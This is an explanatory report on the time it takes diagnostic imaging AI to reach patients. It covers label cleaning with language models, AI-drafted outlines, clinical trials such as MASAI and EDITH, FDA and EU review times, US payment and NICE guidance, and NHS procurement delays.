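Radiologists write a report on nearly every scan, and software can turn the reports into labels without anyone opening the images again. Older programs did this with fixed rules and had trouble with negative statements. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes an X-ray that the software labelled as pneumonia, although its report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Two radiologists checked 120 labels from each of two public collections, which together hold about 600,000 X-rays, and each radiologist disagreed with 41–51% of the labels. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between doctors, but error rates near that level would badly distort any test that relied on the labels.

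Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle such sentences better. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 findings and compared the results with the collection's existing labels. The two sets matched 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% of the time for enlarged lymph nodes, which matter for judging how far a lung cancer has spread. Radiologists reread a sample of the reports where the labels differed and agreed with the model in 91 of 99 lymph node cases and 72 of 97 cases involving other findings. The model was therefore wrong in about a quarter of the cases they reread for other findings, too often for its labels to replace the old ones without a check.

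In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) timed the labelling of 2,923 CT reports about blood clots in the lungs.

| Method | Time for 2,923 reports | Reports with every item correct |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 32.8 hours | 95.0% |
| Language models alone (average) | 12.4 hours | 85.1% |
| Fixed rules, then a language model for what the rules could not handle | Under 2 hours | 98.5% |

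The comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the team built its answer key from the output of the same rules and corrected by hand only the items the rules had flagged as faulty. The bias is probably small. A companion paper, *Who labels best?* (2026), checked 400 of the unflagged items and found no mistakes. But the hospitals had written these reports on a fixed template, and free text would be harder to label.

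The method saved about 31 hours, less than one working week. At the radiologists' speed of 40 seconds per report, one person would need about 271 hours to label the 24,434 chest CT reports, so the saving matters mainly for large collections. Both teams checked the labels against the reports, not the scans, so if a radiologist overlooked a tumour, even a perfect reading of the report would label the scan as healthy.

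### Outlines and AI drafts

Labelling a whole image means choosing one option from a short list. Some tools must also be trained to find a tumour's exact position, so an expert traces its edge, often on many slices of the same scan. Developers increasingly have a program draw a first outline for the expert to correct.

The drafts usually come from pre-trained models, which have already learned from a large collection and so need fewer new examples for each task. Gulshan's team used a simple form of this, starting with a network that could already recognise everyday objects, which improved their results. According to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), general outlining models often do poorly on scans, so developers adapted one with 1.5 million medical images to create MedSAM. Its successor cut the time to outline a lesion on CT or MRI from more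 than 500 seconds to 65–74 seconds. Somebody still had to produce the outlines for those collections, but later projects can benefit from that work.

Most time savings elsewhere are smaller. *SAMed-2* (2025) timed one heart specialist using its developers' own model. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* and *Evaluation of segmentation accuracy and the improvement of time effectiveness* concern radiation treatment, where staff outline organs to calculate the dose each one receives. *AI Improves Agreement and Reduces Time for Quantifying Metabolic Tumour Burden* covers lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system.

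| Outlining task | By hand | Correcting an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| One frame of a heart MRI | 10 min | 1.3 min |
| Ten organs in the head and neck | 21 min | 9 min |
| Lymphoma in one patient | 7.5 min | 4 min |
| Liver | 28 min | 15 min |
| Right kidney | 8.5 min | 3 min |

Labelling the ten head and neck organs by hand for 1,000 patients, with three experts each, would take 1,060 hours, or about 33 working weeks. The program drew its draft in 20 seconds, so experts spent nearly all of the remaining nine minutes checking and correcting it. A more accurate draft would therefore save time, but a faster computer would save almost none. The lymphoma specialists saved no time with drafts in 9 of 32 cases.

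An AI's draft label can also pull the expert towards its mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on screen. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they dropped a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first judgement, and more when they were short of time, as hired graders may be.

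Agreement between experts is harder to interpret when they correct the same draft. The lymphoma specialists' measurements differed by 14% when they worked by hand and by 6% when they corrected the same draft. The draft may have removed careless differences, or it may have led both specialists to the same error. Their typical measurement hardly changed, which makes a consistent bias less likely, but the draft could still have caused errors in single patients.

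Testing AI-assisted labelling against labels that contain the same mistakes the AI learned will make it look better than it is. Baltay and colleagues had 51 secondary school students label the knee X-rays with and without an AI assistant trained on labels from the same public collection. With the AI's help, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against those labels. When scored against the radiology panel on the 27 knees with a clear answer, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be chance. Twenty-seven images are too few to rule out a real benefit, and results from students may not hold for specialists.

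The safest protection is to have experts label the tuning and test cases before they see any draft. That gives up some of the time saved, but probably not much. Krause and colleagues put fewer than 6,000 photographs through full discussion for tuning and testing combined, compared with the 1.6 million they used for training.

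## Why does it take years to show that a tool helps patients?

Once a team has its labelled cases, a first test takes weeks. Gulshan and colleagues needed two months, but the high AUROC they reported measures only how well their program sorts retinal photographs. To find out whether the program helps people with diabetes keep more of their sight, researchers have to follow patients, because the outcome also depends on whether a clinic photographs them and whether anyone acts on the result.

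### Five kinds of test

Testers have five main ways to check a tool, ranging from quick and cheap to slow and expensive. The times in the table are rough because they come from individual projects, not a survey.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the same source | Whether the tool learned a pattern or memorised its examples | Whether it works elsewhere | Weeks |
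| Stored cases from other hospitals | Whether accuracy survives other scanners and patients | Whether doctors decide better with it | Weeks to run, often months to get the data |
| Reader study | Whether doctors judge stored cases better with it | How they use it on a working day | Months |
| Silent running on live patients | Whether it copes with real data as they arrive | Whether care changes | A week to many months |
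| Randomised trial | Whether care or health improves | Whether other sites and later versions do as well | One to five years |

A program with millions of adjustable settings can memorise its training cases, so developers set some patients aside before training and test on those. But these patients come from the same hospitals as the training cases, with the same machines and referral habits. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models for antipsychotic treatment worked well in the setting that supplied their training data but hardly better than chance in another.

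In a reader study, doctors judge the same stored cases with and without the tool, usually some weeks apart so that they forget their first answers. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues was a reader study. The doctors know that no patient depends on their answers, and they are rarely as rushed as they would be at work. When a waiting room is full, they may rely on the tool either more or less than they did in the study.

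In silent running, a hospital feeds the tool live data but hides its answers from staff. This exposes problems that don't show up in stored files, such as a blood test that reaches the record hours late. Fosset and colleagues use a seven-day silent test in their example of an updated sepsis program. A week is long enough to check that the data arrive and the scores look normal, but too short to measure accuracy for a rare disease. A clinic that takes 500 mammograms a week and finds five cancers per 1,000 would need 40 weeks to find 100 cancers.

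None of these tests shows that patients do better. The trial behind IDx-DR did not show this either, because every participant got both the software and the specialist reading, so there was no group without the tool. In a randomised trial, the tool is assigned by chance, so the two groups are alike on average and a later difference between them probably comes from the tool and the way staff used it. Fosset and colleagues recommend a small trial in one hospital and then a larger one in many, but would let low-risk tools with consistent results elsewhere go straight to monitored use. Regulators already clear some tools without any clinical study.

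### The MASAI trial

The most complete example is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It compared the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with one in which software scored each mammogram for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomised women between April 2021 and December 2022 and analysed 105,915 of them, 53,043 screened with AI and 52,872 without.

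The results came out in stages. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes the two interim reports, on reading workload and on cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists | Reported |
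|---|---|---|---|
| Reading work | 44% less | – | 2023 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2025 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | January 2026 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | January 2026 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | January 2026 |

The order depends on how soon each result is available. The number of readings is known the same day. If two radiologists read each of 100 mammograms, they do 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, which would mean that about 88 women had one reader and 12 had two. The number of cancers found at screening is known a few weeks later, when the biopsy results are back.

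Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are the best available sign of what screening missed, but label latency means it takes years to count them. Gommers and colleagues counted diagnoses up to the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The last women joined in December 2022, so their two-year follow-up ended in December 2024. The team then took 13 months to gather and analyse the diagnoses and publish the paper, which appeared on 31 January 2026. Using twice as many hospitals might have cut recruitment by ten months, but the two-year follow-up would still have been necessary.

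The number of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without. Counts of that size vary by nine or ten through chance alone, so a gap of 11 is weak evidence of a real reduction. A standard calculation gives a plausible range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to about 18% more. The trial's main question was whether AI was worse than two radiologists by more than a margin set in advance, and it was not. This is good evidence that a screening service can cut reading work by almost half without missing many more cancers, but not that women will have fewer cancers between screenings.

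Reports that claimed reductions in particular types of interval cancer were too confident. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents a reduction in the more dangerous interval cancers as a finding, and Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, gives a 16% lower rate of invasive ones. These are subsets of the same 175 or so cases, so chance could even more easily produce a difference.

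The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it did not depend on a fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which with AI is 6.4 divided by 7.95. If the AI group had found its extra cancers and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the gain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, so AI brought the diagnosis forward by up to two years. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The next round of screening can help to separate these two groups, because cancers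 found early should be missing from it.

### How many patients a trial needs

MASAI was too small to settle the question of interval cancers, although it was one of the largest trials of medical AI. A standard formula shows why. Suppose that a share p₁ of patients have the outcome without the tool and a share p₂ have it with the tool. The number of patients needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

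The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and 80% chance of detecting a real one. For interval cancers, p₁ is 0.00176 and p₂ is 0.00155, so the part in square brackets is 0.0033 and the squared difference is 0.000000044. This gives about 590,000 women in each group.

| Comparison | Rates per 1,000 women | Women needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 45,000 |
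| Interval cancers, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | 590,000 |
| Cancers found by a newer and an older version (invented example) | 6.7 and 6.4 | 1.1 million |

MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group, enough for the first comparison but only about an eleventh of what the second would need. The squared difference at the bottom of the formula has the largest effect on trial size, since halving the difference makes the trial about four times larger. Rare outcomes also require larger trials. If interval cancers were ten times as common and still fell by 12%, about 58,000 women in each group would be enough.

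It is even harder to show that a tool prevents deaths. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in Ghana's *New Statesman* newspaper, reports that more than two million British women attend screening each year and that this prevents about 1,300 deaths, or roughly one for every 1,600 women. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, it would prevent one more death for every 16,000 women. In a group the size of MASAI's, that is about three fewer deaths, spread over many years and hard to detect among all the others.

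### When a newer version arrives before the results

According to Hall, MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical. ScreenPoint had released newer versions before the final report came out, so a hospital that bought the product in 2026 would probably have got software that the trial had not tested.

Fosset and colleagues conclude from cases like this that conventional trials are poorly suited to clinical AI. They add that medical practice also changes. New international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis in 2016, so a sepsis trial under way at the time would have ended up measuring a different outcome from the one it started with. Their argument is strongest for hospital prediction tools, which depend on how staff record and treat patients. It is weaker for mammography, because makers generally keep imaging software fixed between releases and the appearance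 of breast cancer did not change between 2021 and 2026. If a new version is at least as accurate as the old one, the old trial is still evidence in support of it.

Researchers can check much of this in weeks by running the new version on the trial's stored mammograms, whose outcomes they already know. But if the new version marks a spot that nobody noticed at the time, they have no biopsy to show whether it was cancer, unless the woman was later diagnosed. The check also can't show how radiologists would respond to a version that flags twice as many scans.

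An adaptive trial has rules, fixed before it starts, for changing course as results come in, such as dropping a version that does badly. A platform trial also keeps one permanent set of protocols, hospitals and approvals, so that a new version can join as another group. This saves set-up time but does not shorten follow-up. It also cannot easily rank versions, since telling 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women from 6.4 would take over two million women. Fosset and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary sepsis program, not with a diagnostic tool that has been through such a trial.

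Staggered roll-outs have got further. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool, and they switch it on one after another in random order. Suppose the share of patients diagnosed within a day rises from 50% to 62% at the hospitals that have switched, and from 50% to 56% over the same months at those still waiting. Something else was then improving care everywhere, and the tool accounts for only about six of the twelve points. The design suits hospitals that want the tool anyway, because they all get it and the testing happens during installation. Fosset and colleagues' example is a trial by Manz and colleagues of a program that predicted death rather than diagnosing disease. Doctors received predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die soon, along with prompts to act on them, and had more conversations with high-risk patients about the goals of their care.

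Registry-based trials follow patients through records that health services already keep. This makes very large trials affordable, because nobody has to call hundreds of thousands of people back for a check-up. But researchers still have to wait for the disease to appear, and then for the registry to release the data. Shahbaz and colleagues found in New Zealand that this release can take more than two years.

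Surrogate measures save the most time and are by far the most widely used. A surrogate is an early result that stands in for the one that matters, such as cancers found for deaths prevented. England's LungIMPACT trial of chest X-ray software, for example, measured how quickly patients got a CT scan. But a surrogate can improve without any improvement in patients' health. In MASAI, the early result was 29% more cancers found, while the later one was a smaller and uncertain benefit, 12% fewer cancers between screenings. The early report gave the right answer about workload, but anyone relying on it alone would probably have overestimated the benefit to women.

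### EDITH

Britain is now running a larger trial of the same idea. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will cover nearly 700,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* had already reported a prospective study in Scotland. MASAI could not settle whether the approach would work in Britain, because it tested one product, used in one way, in a country that screens women every 18 months to two years, whereas British women are screened every three years.

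The design appears in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a public register of trials. One group gets the usual two expert readers. In the second, one expert reads the mammogram and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert missed. In the third, the AI scores the mammogram first, and one expert reads it if the score is low or two if it is high. The trial randomly assigns each centre a method for each clinic day, so staff do not have to switch methods between women. But women screened on the same day share the same readers, so their results are not fully independent and the trial needs more women.

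The trial also assigns each centre one AI product at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in 2025 that there were five products. That leaves about six centres for each, so an apparent difference between products could easily be due to differences between centres. Near the end, the researchers will therefore run the competing products on the same stored mammograms. If the makers supply their current versions, this will also show how much the software has changed since the trial began.

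EDITH started late. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced it in February 2025, and the BBC expected it to begin that April. The ethics committee approved it on 13 November 2025. Such committees typically decide within about a month, so most of the wait was probably preparation. The register then gave 1 May 2026 as the date for the first participant, but recruitment began in November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that it was under way. The 21 months from announcement to recruitment suggest how much time a permanent platform could save the next product. Even now, a centre may first run the AI alongside two human readers for a short period, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet*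 (2026).

The researchers will first judge the AI on surrogate measures. They want it to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target they chose to match MASAI, with no more than two extra women per 1,000 called back for further tests. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says recruitment will take three years, so those results are unlikely before 2030. The final analysis can't begin until every woman has had another screening or more than three years of follow-up, which will be late 2032 at the earliest.

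EDITH may still not settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. It will have about 220,000 women in each group. Even if the longer British gap between screenings produced twice as many interval cancers as in Sweden, proving a 12% reduction would take about 290,000 in each group. The trial should give a much clearer picture of cost and workload, which may decide whether a service short of radiologists adopts AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut patients' delays.

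## How much time do regulators and payers add?

Once a maker has its test results, it needs a regulator's permission to sell the tool and then a payer willing to cover it. Arranging payment can take much longer than getting permission. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinal screening tool, in 89 days, but American clinics then waited almost three years for a billing code that described it.

### The US routes

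The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most diagnostic AI falls into the middle one. These tools usually go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. For example, the maker of a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms can compare it with an earlier program, often using stored cases.

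If no suitable predicate exists, a maker can use the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA decides what evidence such a device needs and creates a category for it, and later makers can cite the device as a predicate. In 2026 the agency authorised DeepView, which uses images of burns to predict which areas will not heal within 21 days. Its maker had to show that clinicians judged burns better with the tool than without it. The third route, premarket approval, is for the highest-risk devices and requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective, usually from clinical trials.

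*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 came through the 510(k) route and nine through De Novo, and none needed premarket approval. More than a third of the predicates did not use machine learning, so a maker can support its case by comparing its device with conventional software.

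### How long the FDA takes

The table's 2010–2024 figures come from BCG's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Stake a Claim on Medtech*, an analysis by the consulting firm and a university team. The April–June 2026 figures come from Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Innolitics sells advice on FDA applications, but it took its figures from public FDA records and lists every device with its file number.

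| Devices | Route | Median days from receipt to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6,404 comparable devices without AI, 2010–2024 | 510(k) | 106 |
| 691 AI devices, 2010–2024 | 510(k) | 133 |
| 159 AI devices, 2024 | 510(k), all types | 151 |
| 9 AI devices, 2024 | De Novo | 372 |
| AI devices, April–June 2026 | Traditional 510(k) | 170.5 |
| 12 AI devices, April–June 2026 | Special 510(k) | 29 |
| 2 AI devices, April–June 2026 | De Novo | 328 and 485 |

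A Special 510(k) is a shorter application for certain changes to a maker's own cleared device. In spring 2026 Lunit used one to change the model and outputs of its mammography program. Makers can skip this application for updates listed in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance.

The three 510(k) medians for AI rise from 133 to 151 to 170.5 days, but this does not prove that reviews are getting slower, because the 2024 figure includes 20 Special applications, which pull the median down, and the 2026 figure excludes them. There is also no sign that reviews have become faster.

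Based on what company executives and FDA sources told it, BCG attributes the 27-day gap between AI and other devices to regulators still learning how to assess software and to a shortage of FDA staff who can do it. The agency also lets accredited outside firms do some reviews. They cut the median time for ordinary devices from 114 days to 29, but for AI devices only from 134 to 115. Outside reviewers may be short of the same expertise.

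In 2024 the middle half of AI devices waited between 106 and 230 days, and the full range was 23 to 887 days. The median wait for radiology tools was 146 days, shorter than for tools in other specialties, probably in part because radiology has more predicates to choose from. Bayesian Health's sepsis program, which uses 115 items from a patient's record, apparently waited about 14 months. The FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026, and its file number suggests that the application arrived around the beginning of March 2025.

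Total review times include the time companies take to answer the FDA's questions. The agency aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, but it doesn't count the days it spends waiting for answers, and the company can take up to 180 days to reply. If an application took 151 days and the FDA used its full 90, the company used the other 61.

FDA review times do not include the time a company spends preparing its application. More than five months passed between the last participant joining the IDx-DR trial and the FDA receiving the De Novo request, longer than the review took. That review was unusually quick for a De Novo. The FDA had named IDx-DR a "breakthrough" device, a status that brings priority review and more contact with the agency. The published medians also cover only successful applications. If the FDA rejects a 510(k) and the maker starts again with a De Novo request, the De Novo review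 time does not include the time spent on the 510(k).

### Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, makers of most diagnostic tools must now apply to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has appointed to check devices. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, normally puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher on a scale from I to III. Makers can usually certify class I devices themselves, and many software makers did so under the older rules.

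*New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, by the Portuguese technology institute IPN, summarises a European Commission survey from August 2025 that asked notified bodies, which certify medical devices in the EU, how long certification takes on average after the contract is signed. For a certificate covering a company's quality system, the kind that class IIa and IIb software usually needs, 51% said 13 to 18 months and 36% said 6 to 12. Certificates that also cover a detailed review of one product took longer. Reaching a signed contract adds about two months before this period, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

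A tool at the middle of the 13–18 month band would therefore take about 17.5 months from application to certificate, more than three times the 2024 median for a US 510(k). The European certificate also includes an audit of the manufacturer's quality system, which the FDA checks separately, so the two figures are not fully comparable. In Europe, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of the time on average, which over 15.5 months is nine months with the manufacturer and six and a half with the notified body. Incomplete applications were the most common reason for refusal, at 39%, and another 26% of refusals went to manufacturers who had applied to a body that was not authorised for their type of device. Manufacturers could have avoided many of these refusals by checking before they applied.

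Notified bodies also have a backlog. GMP Compliance's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that members of their trade association had received 25,978 applications under the Medical Device Regulation by the end of 2025. They had issued 17,260 certificates under that law and its counterpart for laboratory tests, so at least 8,700 device applications had not led to a certificate. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that the running total of certificates rose 45% in 2025, from 11,292 to 16,453, after doubling the year before. The number issued each year fell less sharply, from about 5,600 in 2024 to 5,200 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, 8,700 applications would take about 20 months to clear, although some will fail or have already been withdrawn.

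Many applications in that queue are for devices that have been on sale for years. Makers of older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class, to move to the new rules, according to the European Commission (2025), and new AI tools compete with them for the same reviewers. RAPS cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product range to cope with the rules. The EU has begun to act on the delays with a 2026 regulation that sets the first maximum timelines for notified bodies, according to the consultancy I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*.

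### The AI Act dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including any AI medical device that needs a notified body. Makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Another new date, 2 December 2027, applies to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring software, and not to medical devices as such.

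A tool that gets its certificate in 2026 therefore spends no time on the high-risk duties. From 2028, the time these duties add will depend on how much they repeat the device rules. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Commission can limit a requirement of the Act where another law already gives equivalent protection. Lawmakers exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the Act. That may change, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and alter the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies.

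### Payment in the United States

An American clinic can earn money from a tool only if the service has a billing code and an insurer agrees to cover it and sets a price. The American Medical Association issues the codes. It often gives a new service a temporary code first, and insurers frequently refuse to pay for services with temporary codes. Medicare, the public insurer for people over 65, makes its own decisions on coverage and price, and many private insurers follow them.

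The billing code for automated retinal analysis took effect in January 2021, 33 months after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Regional Medicare contractors set their own prices for it until Medicare set a national price in January 2022.

Payment is harder to get for hospital inpatients, because Medicare pays a fixed sum for each admission, based on the diagnosis and treatment. A program that reads scans therefore usually adds a cost without adding income. Medicare makes a temporary extra payment for some new technologies, normally for two or three years. Viz.ai's stroke-detection program qualified for up to $1,040 per patient from October 2020, 32 months after the FDA authorised it. Both products were the first of their kind to go through the payment system, and later tools that fit an existing code can skip much of this wait.

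Claims data suggest that insurers rarely paid for diagnostic AI. The FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI devices by the end of 2024, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted billed uses equal to only about nine per 10,000 privately insured adults over six years. Those data end in 2023 and are now historical, as are the separate figures for retinal screening. The claims data also miss most radiology programs, which have no billing code of their own, so hospitals pay for them from their general budgets without filing a claim.

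Company executives seem to see payment as a harder problem than approval. In BCG's survey, 68% were highly optimistic about winning approval for their AI products, while 50% were highly or moderately optimistic about selling them successfully. BCG expected clearances to accelerate if Congress passed a Senate bill to give algorithm-based services automatic Medicare payment. The bill would bring in more products, but it would also require Medicare to pay for tools that had never been shown to improve patients' health.

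### Use while the evidence is gathered

England has tried to shorten the wait by letting hospitals use a tool before the evidence is complete. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices are worth their cost. In an early-use assessment, it looks at products that regulators have cleared but that have limited evidence or little use in the NHS. It can recommend them for a fixed period while the makers collect more data, and then it assesses them again.

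NICE reached this kind of decision on AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, although it began that assessment under an older programme. The software analyses the video and highlights possible polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. A draft from November 2025 recommended five products, according to Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier* (2025). The final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), added a sixth, CADDIE. Hospitals can use the six products for four years and pay for them from ordinary NHS funds. The companies must arrange funding for the research. NICE will check every year that the research is going ahead and can withdraw the guidance if it is not.

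The reviewers already had 70 studies, mostly randomised trials. These showed that the six products increased the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. But most of the extra adenomas were small, which makes them less likely to become cancer, and the committee could not tell whether the products would prevent any cancers. NICE therefore wants data on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy, which take years to emerge. Without the conditional approval, patients would have had to wait for those data before they could benefit from the products.

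Four other products for finding polyps did not qualify, and two of them had not yet received regulatory approval. The six that qualified may change during the four years. Innolitics lists new US clearances for two of them, MAGENTIQ-COLO and GI Genius, in April and May 2026, within weeks of the NICE guidance.

NICE is now doing the same for software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026) describes draft guidance that would allow the use of five products for two years and ask for more research on two others. The makers would have to show how accurate their tools are in ordinary use and what effect the tools have on the number of biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' health. The table compares the two assessments, using NICE's project pages for colonoscopy and prostate MRI.

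| Step | Colonoscopy | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| NICE selects the topic | 7 February 2024 | 24 October 2025 |
| Scope published | 3 September 2024 | 30 March 2026 |
| Draft guidance | 20 November 2025 | Planned for 11 August 2026, published 23 October |
| Final guidance | 19 March 2026 | Planned for 12 November 2026, still a draft on 2 December |

The colonoscopy assessment took 25 months from selection to final guidance, including a pause that NICE later extended. Notes in NICE's project log suggest that it probably decided on the pause in December 2024 and the extension in June 2025. The committee did not meet until October 2025. The prostate draft came ten weeks late, and Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still described it as a draft on 2 December. If the final version follows the draft by the three months originally planned, it will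 appear in late January 2027, 15 months after selection. Even with the delay, that would be quicker than the colonoscopy assessment.

An NHS hospital does not have to wait for NICE before it buys a cleared tool. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), the plan for the assessment, noted in March that three of the products were already in NHS use, and all three are among the five in the draft. A recommendation gives cautious buyers a reason to act, but it brings no new money, so each hospital still has to fund and make the purchase. For colonoscopy, NICE tells hospitals to consider the upfront costs and to take into account in contract negotiations that its advice may change after four years.

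### What share of the journey is review?

Nobody seems to have timed one diagnostic tool through every step, but durations from separate projects give a rough estimate. Obtaining hospital records takes about nine months, the middle of the Irish range. Google's retinal photographs took eight months to label and two to test. Recruiting participants for the IDx-DR trial took seven months, and preparing the application took about five and a half. Done one after another, these steps would take about 31.5 months before review begins.

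| Review | Length | Share of time from data request to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| US 510(k), 2024 median | 5 months | 14% |
| US De Novo, 2024 median | 12 months | 28% |
| EU certificate, including two months to agree a contract | 17.5 months | 36% |

The 510(k) share of the total time depends on the evidence a maker collects. Without a prospective trial, it rises to about 17%, if preparing the application still takes as long. With a trial as long as MASAI, which took 57 months from the first participant to the final report, the share falls to about 6%. Overlapping steps would shorten the total and raise the share.

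The European figure depends most on who is responsible for the time. If the notified body accounts for 6.5 of the 17.5 months, its work makes up about 13% of the whole journey, and a faster regulator could not remove the other 11 months unless makers also submitted better applications.

US review takes up an even smaller share of the total time when the wait for payment is included. With 33 months added for a billing code, a 510(k) accounts for about 7% of the time and a De Novo about 16%. Halving the median 510(k) review would bring a tool to market about eleven weeks sooner, whereas clinics could have billed for IDx-DR more than a year earlier if its wait for a code had been half as long.

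## Why do cleared tools wait before hospitals use them?

A hospital that wants a cleared tool still has to choose a supplier, sign a contract, connect the software to its computers and satisfy its data and safety officers. Two British studies timed these steps. In both, most hospitals took well over a year, even though national funding was in place before they began.

### The AI Diagnostic Fund

In summer 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 66 of the 124 acute trusts, which run England's general hospitals. These trusts worked through 12 imaging networks, regional groups that cooperate on scanning. NHS England expected contracts in November 2023 and the first patients in December.

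Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) evaluated the first phase in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Between March and September 2024 they interviewed 51 people from networks, trusts and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Ten networks took part, and the team studied three closely. The study may understate the difficulties, because one of the two networks that did not take part was having serious trouble with the project and had no time for researchers.

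The table gives the dates for the three networks.

| | Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | Nov 2023 | Mar 2024 | May 2024 | Sept 2024 |
| First use on patients | Dec 2023 | Sept 2024 | July 2024 | Jan 2025 |
| Months from contract to first use | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Months behind plan at first use | – | 9 | 7 | 13 |

The three networks started a combined 29 months late, and 20 of those months had built up before anyone signed a contract. If the delay is measured to the end of each network's launch period, in December 2024 or January 2025, it totals 37 months, and late contracts account for only a little over half of it.

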